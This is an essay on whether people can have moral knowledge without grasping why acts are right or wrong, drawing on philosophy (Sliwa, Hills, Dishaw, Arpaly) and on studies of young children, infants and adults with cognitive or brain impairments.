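Some philosophers also doubt that deference deprives an action of moral worth. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that testimony can pass on moral reasons, and that people can then act for those reasons. If the friend had told Nina's uncle that Mia took the truck while Ben was playing with it, he could have given it back to Ben for that reason. Sliwa (2015) goes further in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*. She thinks an action has moral worth when the agent does it out of concern for doing right and knowledge that it is right. She doesn't require the agent to know why it is right, so the obedient shopkeeper's action could have moral worth.

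Neil Sinhababu thinks that even knowledge is unnecessary for moral worth. In his example, Ava and Beth each text their rabbi asking whether to return weapons to an angry man who has demanded them back. The rabbi tells Ava not to. A thief intercepts Beth's message, chooses his reply by tossing a coin, and happens to send the same answer. Beth has a justified true belief without knowledge, but her decision to keep the weapons seems to have as much moral worth as Ava's. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that if the women defer without reflection, neither deserves moral credit. If Beth instead asks for reasons, Huang argues, the thief will either reveal himself as an impostor or turn out to know enough ethics to be worth trusting. The first part of this reply assumes what Hills was trying to show, and the second changes the example, since Beth could be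 in a hurry and ask no further questions.

The disagreement about the shopkeeper and the rabbi concerns the moral worth of actions, which is a separate question from whether a belief counts as knowledge. Nina's uncle might deserve little credit for returning a truck because his friend ordered him to, and still know that he ought to return it.

Sliwa does set a limit on deference that matters for the uncle's case. She imagines Sara, who can hardly ever tell right from wrong by herself but willingly follows reliable advisers. To learn from them, Sara has to be able to pick them out, and good moral advisers don't carry a licence as doctors do. She must recognise kindness, honesty and good sense, which already takes some moral competence. Without that competence, she would find good advisers only by luck. The uncle presumably meets this condition, since he has known his friend for years.

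People may not always need to assess someone's reliability to gain moral knowledge from them. A child who believes whatever her honest and sensible mother says could not easily have had a different mother. Her beliefs may therefore be safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false, even though she never assessed her mother's reliability. Sliwa would probably answer that the child will also believe the next adult who talks to her. That is a good reason to question whether she gains knowledge from strangers, but it does not obviously undermine what she learned from her mother.

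### Correct verdicts without reasons

Eleanor and the uncle get their verdicts from other people, but someone can also reach correct verdicts by herself without being able to defend them. Sliwa describes Julie, who is kind and honest and does the right thing in every situation because she notices what matters in it. When asked why, she shrugs and says it was just the right thing to do, or perhaps that it would have been unkind not to help. Her friends go to her with their problems, and she asks questions that draw their attention to things they had missed. Sliwa thinks Julie obviously has deep moral understanding, and defines the capacity for moral understanding as the ability to acquire moral knowledge, which people can gain through perception, emotion or imagination as well as reasoning.

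Her best real example is George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma. On the way to the gallows the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell saw for the first time how wrong it was to cut short a healthy life. He didn't come to see this by reasoning, and the experience needn't have made him better at arguing. A reader who supports capital punishment will doubt that Orwell learned a moral truth, but may still accept that people can come to understand a wrong by seeing it.

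Riaz calls people like Julie silent experts. When the Getty Museum was about to buy a supposedly ancient Greek statue, a leading expert on Greek sculpture felt that something was wrong with it but couldn't say what. Riaz suggests that a person with long experience of other people's troubles could judge moral cases in the same way, and that the best explanation of her record of good advice would be that she knows why acts are right or wrong. Riaz also imagines Tara, whose judgement is excellent but who belongs to a devout community and explains all her verdicts by the will of the deity. If those explanations are wrong, Tara fails Hills's test, even though her judgements respond to the right things.

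These experts explain more than they seem to. "It would be unkind not to help" is quite a good reason. The museum's expert could presumably have found the fault in the statue with more time, and other experts could check her opinion against the evidence. A moral expert is much harder to check, as Riaz acknowledges when she assumes that moral success is sometimes verifiable. If a person gave correct verdicts and nothing else, with no sense of what mattered in the situation, it would be hard to tell her from someone who had memorised them.

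Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that an important kind of moral understanding is understanding how a fact bears on what to do. This offers a way to distinguish moral understanding from mere moral knowledge without relying on the ability to explain. Suppose you are lying in bed on a Sunday morning, wondering whether to go jogging, when you remember that you promised to help a friend move house. You stop thinking about jogging and start thinking about what to wear for lifting furniture. You understand how the promise bears on what to do, even if you have no idea why promises create reasons, which philosophers still dispute.

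Someone who explains very well can also lack this. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price. He can explain in detail that this would be wrong because he couldn't justify it to the people who need the medicine, but he doesn't count its being wrong as a reason against doing it. He never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price, whereas a weak-willed manager would reach that conclusion and raise it anyway.

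One might object that the manager can't understand why his plan is wrong, because he doesn't understand what wrongness is. Dishaw replies that people can understand why something has a property while being partly mistaken about the property. Suppose Noor thinks that a bachelor is either an unmarried man or a man who hasn't spoken to his wife for over a month. She still understands why her selfish and irritable brother is a bachelor, because she knows why he is unmarried. Her mistake would matter only if it affected the explanation. If Dishaw is right, a person needs some idea of wrongness to understand why an act is wrong, but she can be confused about much of it.

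On Hills's view, someone who reaches correct verdicts but has no reasons for them can know that an act is wrong without understanding why. Sliwa and Riaz would say she understands if her verdicts come from sensitivity to what makes acts right or wrong. Dishaw would want to see how she deliberates. If Nina wants a toy that another child is using and waits because he is using it, she understands how that fact bears on what to do. If she waits only because the teacher is watching, her correct verdict about Mia shows much less understanding.

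### Huckleberry Finn

A person can also respond to the right reasons and reach the wrong verdict. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways stop him, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and afterwards feels that he has done wrong.

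Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) treats Huck's case as a conflict between his sympathy and his bad morality. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. She thinks that weeks of talking to Jim and relying on him have led Huck to see Jim as a person much like himself, although Huck never puts it that way. When he protects Jim, he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes the action right. His action therefore has moral worth, even though he sincerely believes it is wrong. A boy who kept quiet to avoid a confrontation would not deserve this credit.

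Huck doesn't believe that he is acting rightly, so he doesn't know it. Sliwa thinks moral worth requires that knowledge, so on her view his action isn't morally worthy, however good the feelings behind it. Arpaly's verdict seems closer to what most readers think. Sliwa could reply that readers admire Huck's character rather than his action, or that they would admire him more if he had realised he was right.

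Dishaw discusses a similar but less dramatic case. Anna, a journalist going to a war zone, has to decide whether to tell her parents. She weighs the lie she would have to tell against the sleepless nights they would have if they knew, and wrongly decides to lie. Dishaw says that she has partial moral understanding despite her mistake. Huck perhaps has less, since he would never offer Jim's humanity as a reason when deliberating. On a questionnaire that asked only for verdicts, Huck would still lose marks on the case where he behaved best, while a boy who had memorised that slavery is wrong but felt nothing for Jim would get full marks.

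### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy studied how ordinary adults respond when someone challenges their reasons for a moral judgement. For *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), which they never published in a journal, they interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In one story, a brother and sister sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a donated body that is due to be incinerated. For comparison, the students also discussed a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife. The interviewer challenged every reason the students gave.

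In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt reports that only 20 per cent of the students thought the siblings' behaviour was acceptable, and only 13 per cent thought the behaviour of the woman in the laboratory was. Students often objected that the siblings might have a disabled child, dropped the point when the interviewer reminded them about the contraception, and looked for another. Many ended by saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but still thought it was. This is called moral dumbfounding, and it was much rarer with the story about the drug. Haidt concluded that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and find reasons for them later.

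Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman dispute this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would be unharmed. Others thought incest was wrong whatever its consequences, which is a reason even if an interviewer refuses to accept it. Once they took account of both groups, almost none of their 53 participants were dumbfounded.

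Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that it produced the judgement. When they excluded only people who had both agreed with the reason and mentioned it unprompted, dumbfounding reappeared. Few participants applied the principle about harm consistently to other cases. Royzman's group is probably right that people still have doubts that a story is meant to rule out, but McHugh's results suggest that these doubts don't explain every case of dumbfounding.

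Even if dumbfounding is common, it doesn't show that verdicts without reasons are never knowledge. The stories remove the things that usually make such acts wrong. Ordinary incest often involves coercion and damage to a family, and Haidt designed his case to have neither. If people recognise wrongness as Williamson thinks they do, a capacity that works well on ordinary incest might get Haidt's case wrong. The students' confidence after losing their reasons is then grounds for doubting their verdict on the siblings, but not their verdict on ordinary incest. In Nina's case, the reasons are still present. Ben was playing with the truck and cried when Mia took it, whether or not Nina could defend her verdict to an interviewer.

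## Do young children have moral knowledge, and how much do they grasp?

Jean Piaget, a founder of the study of moral development, described a stage at which young children adopt rules from adults and treat them as absolute. Researchers saw preschoolers this way for decades, according to BOLD's *Young children don’t blindly adopt adult norms*. If Nina is at that stage, she thinks Mia was wrong to take the truck mainly because adults forbid snatching, not because Ben cried. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this idea by asking children to imagine that adults allow acts like snatching.

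### Suppose the teacher said it was all right

Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana developed the standard test, known as the moral/conventional task. A researcher shows a child pictures of simple events, such as one child hitting another or a child coming to school in pyjamas. The researcher asks how bad each event was, whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, if there were no rule against it, or if it happened in another school, and why. According to Turiel's theory, children will call hitting wrong whatever the teacher says and wherever it happens, but will accept wearing pyjamas to school if the teacher allows it.

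In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Smetana tested 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five. They judged ten offences at nursery, some moral, such as hitting, and some conventional, such as not saying grace before a snack. The children thought the moral offences were more serious and deserved more punishment. They were also more likely to say these would be wrong even without a rule.

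Many later studies found the same pattern. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies of preschoolers' moral judgements, and reports that three-year-olds call hitting wrong even if parents and teachers allow it, but accept calling a teacher by her first name if she agrees. In *The origins of morality*, Killen (2018) gives the example of eating spaghetti with your hands, which children think is fine if an adult says so. She dates the first moral judgements to about age three and a half, but says they meet only some of the criteria.

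Children also give different reasons, saying that hitting is wrong "because it hurts" but tending to mention rules for conventional offences. A child can often see the hurt for herself. Nucci and Turiel (1976) recorded 98 offences in four preschools and concluded that a victim's reaction shows the offender what was unjust about the act. Breaking a convention, for example by wearing pyjamas, doesn't make another child cry.

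However, children still appeal to authority after the age of four. *Moral Reasoning about Aggressive Behavior in Relation to Type of Aggression* describes a study of Californian six-, eight- and ten-year-olds in which the younger children appealed to authority more often than the older ones. The study mixed moral and conventional offences, so it doesn't show that six-year-olds think hitting is wrong because a teacher forbids it.

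### Thirty children who mostly refused permission for everything

A recent study fits the theory less well. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed 62 American four-year-olds short videos and asked them to rate each action on a scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very nice". The children rated hitting, pushing, pulling hair and tearing up another child's picture as worse than conventional offences such as wearing pyjamas to school. But they thought taking more chalk than another child was only about as bad as the conventional offences. Telling them first that both children had done equal work to bring the chalk outside made no difference.

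The researchers also asked 30 of the children whether the actions they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. The answer was no in 70 per cent of cases for harmful actions and 64 per cent for conventional offences, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One of Yucel's earlier studies had found the same thing with four-year-olds.

A study of only 30 children can easily miss a modest difference, but the theory predicts a large one, because most children should have let the teacher decide about pyjamas. The children may have been reluctant to call something okay just after calling it bad, or they may treat nearly all rules as binding. *Preschoolers but not adults treat instrumental norms as imperatives* reports a finding of that kind in its title. Instrumental norms are rules for getting a practical task done. If Nina thinks every rule is binding, her refusal to let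 a teacher permit hitting is weak evidence of how she thinks about hitting.

The children still rated harm as worse. This is weaker evidence for Turiel's theory, since a child could think hitting and wearing pyjamas are the same kind of offence, with hitting the more serious, as an adult thinks of speeding and illegal parking. The children also accepted the teacher's permission in three in ten of their answers about harmful actions, so the claim that four-year-olds reject it is true of most of them at best.

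### Where stroking hurts

A better test of whether children care about the harm or only about the rule separates the two. In *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment* (1996), Philip Zelazo, Charles Helwig and Anna Lau told children and adults about ordinary animals and about strange ones that enjoyed being hit and felt pain when stroked. A child who had learned only that hitting is naughty and stroking is nice should approve of stroking the strange animals, but even three-year-olds tended to judge by whether the animal got hurt. Parents don't teach children not to stroke such animals, so the children must have worked out their verdict from the harm.

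This result and the children's reasons are stronger evidence of grasp than their answers about permission. If a four-year-old like Nina treats hitting differently from pyjamas, she meets Semler's condition for having moral concepts. She also knows something about why hitting is wrong, because she can mention the pain and apply the same consideration to an unfamiliar case. On Hills's list of abilities, she would do reasonably well at drawing conclusions from reasons and less well at giving explanations.

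It is hard to say how well young children can explain their moral judgements. Yucel and colleagues asked children whether pictures of someone unfairly taking chalk belonged with those of hitting or those of pyjamas, and why. Between 60 and 72 per cent gave no reason. But the children grouped the pictures more or less at random, so many of them may have had no reason to give, and they might have explained easily why hitting is bad. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, warn that a child who can't answer a question may still understand the matter when asked in a way that suits her age.

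Like most adults, Nina surely lacks a general account of wrongness. Three- and four-year-olds are therefore poor examples of people who have moral knowledge without any grasp of moral properties, though they may be good examples of people who have it without a theory.

The truck is also an easier case than the chalk, because Ben was crying. Yucel and colleagues report earlier work in which children judged unfairness more severely once researchers pointed out the harm it did, for instance by saying that the other child was sad. If Ben had shrugged and picked up another toy, Nina might have thought that what Mia did was about as bad as sitting in the wrong place at story time.

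### Whipping sailors

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that the task reveals two distinct kinds of rule. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues argued in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) that researchers had relied on the kinds of harm found in playgrounds. They asked adults about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. When the story was set on a modern ship, only about one in ten thought this was OK. When it was set three hundred years ago, when whipping was common and nobody had forbidden it, about half did. Whipping harms the victim just as hitting does, but many adults judged whether it was wrong by the customs of the time.

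Harmless acts that people still consider wrong are a problem for accounts that tie moral judgement to harm. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed adults and older children in Brazil and Philadelphia. One story was about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said that somebody should stop the family and that the act would be wrong in other countries too, even though it hurt nobody. Richard Shweder and colleagues had earlier found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, considered it a very serious wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death.

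Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the Indian participants had different beliefs about the facts and thought that the son's meal would harm his father's soul. Someone who believes that is condemning a harm, just as a four-year-old does. The reply explains the chicken case well but the dog case much less well, unless participants thought, without saying so, that somebody would suffer.

Paulo Sousa and colleagues argued that people think a harm is wrong when they find it unjust. Someone who accepts the whipping of a sailor may think he deserved the punishment, whereas the playground stories contain no such justification. A similar exchange followed *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency across Seven Societies* (2015), for which Daniel Fessler, Stich and colleagues questioned people in seven societies, five of them small-scale. They found that people judged wrongs less severely if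 the acts had happened long ago or far away, or if an important person had approved of them. Jared Piazza and Sousa answered that most of those who had condemned an act still thought it was wrong under these changed circumstances, only less so.

The critics are probably right that seriousness, authority and generality don't always go together. This is a bigger problem for Semler's condition than for the view that Nina has moral knowledge. If many adults don't clearly distinguish moral from conventional rules, then either they lack moral concepts or having those concepts doesn't require making the distinction, and the second is more plausible. None of the critics' cases shows that young children are indifferent to harm when they condemn hitting.

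Cross-cultural evidence on simple harms is also reassuring. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, cite a new study led by Haleh Yazdi for the claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. Cultures differ on such questions as whether one may use force to defend one's honour or on an authority's orders.

### Accidents

Suppose Mia had tripped and broken the truck. A three-year-old might judge her as harshly as if she had smashed it on purpose. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that children of about three often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident "naughty", but they still base punishment on the outcome until they are about seven.

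Kupfer and colleagues note that young children often judge by outcomes even when they understand what the person intended. So judging an accident harshly need not mean that a child can't tell it from an attack, which would be a serious gap in her grasp of wrongness. They suggest that the children may think people ought to take care, and so treat the accident as carelessness. Children do judge an accident more harshly when the person was careless. If they are right, three-year-olds are stricter than adults but not especially confused. Adults also assign some punishment for accidents, and people over sixty tend to condemn them more than younger adults do.

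Even so, Nina's verdicts on accidents are less secure than her verdict on the snatching. If she calls Mia naughty for tripping over a toy that nobody could have seen, she is wrong. But Mia obviously took the truck on purpose, so errors about accidents needn't make Nina's verdict on the snatching unsafe.

Children may have some sensitivity to intentions years before they make full use of it in their moral judgements. Forbes and colleagues describe experiments in which eight-month-olds preferred puppets that had tried and failed to help. Preferring a well-meaning puppet is presumably easier than deciding how much good intentions should excuse.

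### Whose word a child will take

If Nina believed every adult about everything, her verdict on Mia might be mere deference. Young children are trusting about facts. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Vikram Jaswal and colleagues had an adult repeatedly tell three-year-olds that a sticker was under the wrong cup, and the children kept believing her. But by four, children are more selective. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris found that four-year-olds preferred to learn new words from a speaker who had named familiar objects correctly rather than from one who had named them incorrectly.

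Psychologists have studied trust in factual testimony much more than trust in moral testimony. The nearest common substitute for a test of moral trust is the permission question, in which a teacher offers a moral opinion by saying that hitting is okay. Most children reject that opinion, but the responses of the 30 four-year-olds showed that children may also reject a teacher's opinion about pyjamas.

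Better evidence comes from an experiment in which an adult set a bad example. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, children watched an adult punish a doll and then had a turn themselves. Although children of this age tend to copy adults faithfully, they usually punished the doll that had behaved badly even when the adult had punished one that hadn't. They acted on their own opinion about who deserved punishment, although only in a pretend world where disagreeing with the adult had no consequences for them.

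So Nina's verdict on the truck is probably her own. On other matters she may have to rely on what others tell her. If her mother tells her it's wrong to read her sister's diary, Nina may believe her without seeing what harm it would do, because she has no secrets yet. This would be a much better example of knowing that an act is wrong without knowing why. One child can have both kinds of moral knowledge, and nobody could tell them apart from her verdicts alone.

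### Babies and puppets

Some psychologists look for the beginnings of morality in babies too young to talk. For *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. The researchers then offered the babies both characters. All twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

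Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice and failed both times to reproduce a related finding, that 75 per cent of nine-month-olds preferred a puppet that helped another to open a box.

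The largest attempt came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Kelsey Lucca, Hamlin and colleagues published the results in 2025. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and could use the data from 567. In the version with the climber, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

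That is strong evidence against the original finding, or at least against its size, but it doesn't settle whether babies ever prefer helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different story, in which one puppet returned a dropped ball and another took it away. They tested babies over the internet and measured where the babies looked instead of what they reached for. The babies looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues suggest that the hill story has a weaker effect, and that the babies in the ManyBabies study may have been wary of strangers because researchers tested them soon after the pandemic lockdowns. They also say that the preference holds up when all the studies are combined, but the main analysis they cite dates from 2018, before the ManyBabies result.

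The babies' preference, whatever it is for, is easily disrupted. In another of Woo's experiments, one puppet behaved out of character the first time and consistently the next four times. Of 69 infants, 35, or about half, looked longer at the puppet that had been more helpful overall.

Even if later studies confirm the preference for helpers, it would not be a moral belief. A baby might reach for the helper because helpers are useful to have around. Forbes and colleagues point out that the experiments measure social preferences, whereas moral judgements concern what people are obliged to do. To believe that the hinderer acted wrongly, a baby would have to think that it should have acted differently, and that other characters, and perhaps she herself, should act differently in the same situation. A preference also can't be true or false, so it would not by itself be moral knowledge.

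### Between one and three

Toddlers do many things that matter morally. Forbes and colleagues report that between twelve and eighteen months, they begin picking up things that adults have dropped. Dahl and Srinivasan note that by their second birthday, most sometimes try to comfort people in distress. They also hit, bite and kick, and *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that they do so increasingly often during the first half of their second year. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* cites observations of sixteen-month-olds who could anticipate that their mothers would forbid certain things.

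A toddler can want another child to stop crying without thinking that anybody ought to comfort him. She can also expect to be told "no" in the same way that she expects a splash when she drops a toy in the bath. Neither requires a concept of wrongness. Semler's view that toddlers can act but have no moral concepts seems right for a child of eighteen months.

It is less obviously right for a child of two and a half. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011) describes a study by Smetana and Braeges (1990) of children in their third year. They were more likely to say that unprovoked hitting was wrong at home and at another day-care centre than to say this about not putting toys away. On the other measures, they didn't yet distinguish moral from conventional offences. By about three and a half, children also treated moral offences as more serious and less dependent on rules.

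A two-and-a-half-year-old who thinks that hitting is wrong everywhere, but can't yet give any reason, may be the best example of moral knowledge with very little grasp. But her answers could also show only that she strongly dislikes hitting and has learned the word "naughty". If Semler is right about what a moral concept requires, she has no moral belief and so no moral knowledge. If concepts come by degrees, she may know that hitting is wrong months before she can say why.

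## What do adults with cognitive or emotional impairments show?

In a few years Nina will probably explain her moral verdicts much better than she does at four. Some adults never learn to explain theirs very well, and others lose abilities they once had. A man with Down syndrome, a retired teacher with Alzheimer's disease and a prisoner with psychopathy differ in how well they reason, remember, feel for other people and notice what others intend, and each of these abilities may affect moral judgement differently. Philosophers looking for people who know right from wrong without understanding it sometimes mention all these adults together despite these differences.

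### Intellectual disability

People with intellectual disability have an IQ below about 70 and have needed help with everyday life since childhood. Psychologists have mostly studied their moral reasoning by asking them to justify their opinions. In *The psychometric properties of the Socio-Moral Reflection Measure*, Langdon, Murphy and colleagues (2010) interviewed 32 men with intellectual disability (average IQ 59) and 28 men without (average IQ 102), asking them why such things as keeping promises and obeying the law matter. The researchers scored the answers by their stage in John Gibbs's theory of moral development. People at the first stage appeal to authority and punishment, at the second to what they can expect in return, and at later stages to relationships and the needs of society.

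General intelligence accounted for many of the differences between the two groups, but not for those in the overall score or in reasoning about the law, where the men with intellectual disability were mainly at the second stage.

The men also took a test in which they chose between ready-made reasons. Langdon and his colleagues had expected this to suit the men with intellectual disability better, since many of them struggle to put their thoughts into words. But when these men took both tests again two weeks later, their choices had changed a good deal, while their interview scores were fairly stable. So replacing open questions with multiple choice isn't an easy way to find out what someone understands but can't express.

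Neither test gives good evidence about whether a person's verdicts are correct. A man might say he should keep a promise to his neighbour because otherwise she won't help him next time. That is a poor reason, but he may still know that he should keep the promise.

Morales and Rogé (2016), in *Blame attribution among people with developmental disability*, summarise research in which participants heard six short stories about harm and said how much blame the person who caused it deserved. The harm was either deliberate or accidental, and it varied in severity. In one story, Peter is jealous of Jim's iPod, borrows it and drops it on purpose, but it still works. Adolescents and adults with Down syndrome gave more blame for deliberate harm than for accidents, and more for serious damage than for slight damage. They combined intention and damage in much the same way as other people of their age,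 though they gave somewhat more weight to the damage and less to the intention.

Morales and Rogé conclude that it would be an exaggeration to call these adults severely immature in moral judgement just because they can't defend their verdicts with sophisticated arguments. The finding is hard to check, because their summary gives no sample sizes and the paper they cite for the results on Down syndrome is about romantic love. If the finding is right, these adults respond to facts that make an act better or worse, even if they can't say much about those facts. They would then be doing more than repeating a rule against dropping other people's things.

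David Shoemaker's *Responsibility and Disability* (2009) makes it more plausible that adults with mild intellectual disability grasp something important. It compares them to adults with psychopathy. People who know adults with mild intellectual disability well hold them responsible for much of what they do, whereas many theorists doubt that people with psychopathy belong to the moral community at all. Shoemaker thinks the ability to take up another person's point of view emotionally and be moved by it explains this difference. Skill at abstract reasoning can't explain it, since some people with psychopathy are very clever.

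Suppose Sam, who has a mild intellectual disability, borrows his flatmate's radio without asking and breaks it. When she tells him how upset she is, he can feel sorry for her and see her distress as a reason not to do it again. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), Shoemaker distinguishes responsibility for what an action reveals about a person's character, judgement of reasons and regard for others. Sam may be bad at weighing reasons and still be fully accountable for how much regard he shows his flatmate.

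Shoemaker's argument concerns responsibility, but a man who treats his flatmate's distress as a reason also understands, in Dishaw's sense, how it bears on what to do. He is therefore a poor example of someone who lacks grasp of moral properties. The argument doesn't extend to people with profound intellectual disability, many of whom have no language. They couldn't have taken part in any of these studies, so we can't assume the results apply to them.

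### Dementia

Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory first. Ronald Dworkin argued that people in its later stages can no longer form a view of what makes their lives good as a whole, so doctors and relatives should follow the wishes they expressed when they were well. Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed, arguing in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they have lost any sense of their life as a whole.

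Jaworska holds that valuing something is more than wanting it. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't, but if she values honesty, she thinks that it is worth caring about and that it would be a mistake to stop caring. She will often think less of herself when she falls short. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, whose dementia was well advanced when the psychologist Steven Sabat studied him. Dr B was eager to help with Sabat's research because he saw it as a serious project, and he regarded the games at his day centre as filler.

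The capacity that leads someone to help with research could also support a moral judgement, though helping isn't itself one. A woman who can't remember this morning might still be ashamed when she realises that she has been rude to a nurse. She may also believe that she mustn't tell her sister about a certain letter, having forgotten why. People often keep knowledge after losing the evidence for it. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say where they learned it. If she once had a good reason to keep the letter secret, and her belief has survived, she may know that telling her sister would be wrong without knowing why. But she might equally have confused the letter with another one, which is an easy mistake to make with a failing memory. Jaworska's cases show that some people keep the capacity to value, but they don't show how many do or for how long.

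In behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, personality and emotion change first, and memory can remain fairly good for some time. Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) compared 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. All three groups did well on questions about moral rules, but those with frontotemporal dementia were much more willing to push the man off the footbridge in the trolley case. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reviews this and similar findings, and suggests that people with this dementia probably find the thought of harming someone with their own hands less upsetting because they feel less empathy for the victim.

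### Damage to the prefrontal cortex in adulthood

People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, for normal emotional responses. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage to both sides of this region, caused in adulthood by a burst aneurysm (four people) or tumour surgery (two). Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. All six had unusually weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures, and five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve who had no brain damage.

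Everyone read 50 short stories and answered a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" after each. Eighteen stories raised no moral question. Eleven involved harm at a distance, such as switching a runaway boxcar onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. The other 21 involved more personal harm, and an independent group rated them as much more emotional.

The groups gave similar answers to the first two kinds of story. They also agreed on eight of the personal stories, such as one about abandoning a baby to avoid having to look after it, which every patient rejected. They differed only on the other 13 personal stories, such as one about smothering a baby to save a group of people. The odds of a patient saying yes to these were about five times the odds for someone in either comparison group. That estimate is very rough because there were only six patients, and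 the difference from the healthy group was barely statistically significant. But on each of the 13 stories, a larger share of patients said yes than in either comparison group.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules, including that one shouldn't harm people and that it is better to save more lives. These rules support the same answer in the eight personal stories on which the groups agreed. When the rules conflict, most people reject the killing because it horrifies them, but the patients felt little horror and so tended to choose saving more lives.

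The patients' verdicts didn't necessarily get worse. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say many of the patients' unusual answers were right. Also, the question asked what the patients would do, and a person can admit she would do something she thinks is wrong. The patients gave the obvious answer in cases that had one.

Other research has found mistakes about more ordinary cases. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that these patients tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the person's intention. Suppose a man stirs what he thinks is poison into a colleague's coffee, but it is only sugar. Nobody gets hurt, so anyone who judged by the outcome would be far too lenient. Hardly anyone disputes the answer here, unlike in the case of the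 smothered baby, so mistakes about it are better evidence that the damage deprives people of some moral knowledge.

People with this kind of damage can give sensible answers about how to behave and then behave badly. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that they are counterexamples to internalism, the view that someone who judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that answers to hypothetical questions don't show what the patients judge when they face a real choice. The patients do have emotions. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Koenigs and colleagues report that the patients refused unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. They react strongly when someone wrongs them but much less when they imagine wronging somebody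 else.

### Damage in childhood

The same injury seems to do more harm to a child. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied eight people whose injuries to this region happened by the age of 16 (Ulu 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*). The researchers compared them with nine people who had early damage elsewhere, and reused the earlier results for the six patients injured as adults and the twelve healthy people.

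Patients injured early in life were more likely to approve of harming others or breaking moral rules for their own benefit. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) mentions one such patient who said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Patients injured as adults and healthy participants rarely approved of such things. When a lie would protect other people from harm, the early group answered like everyone else. The researchers concluded that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own.

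Their explanation would fit what happened between Mia and Ben. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and may be told off by a parent or teacher, and normally she comes to find grabbing unpleasant. A child with early damage to this region may see and hear the same reactions without developing that aversion, whereas someone injured at forty developed it long before the injury. If this is right, emotion matters a great deal for acquiring moral knowledge, but people can keep much of that knowledge after the emotion has faded.

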